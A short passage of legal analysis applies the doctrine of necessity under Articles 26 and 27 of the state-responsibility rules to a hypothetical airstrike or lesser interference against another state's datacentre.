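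Necessity cannot excuse aggression, because Article 26 rules out any excuse for breaching a peremptory norm, meaning a rule so fundamental that states may not depart from it. An airstrike on a datacentre would therefore normally need a basis in self-defence or a Security Council decision. Necessity might excuse interference short of force in an extreme case, where a disaster was almost certain and A refused to act. Even then, Article 27 leaves open whether B must compensate A for the damage.
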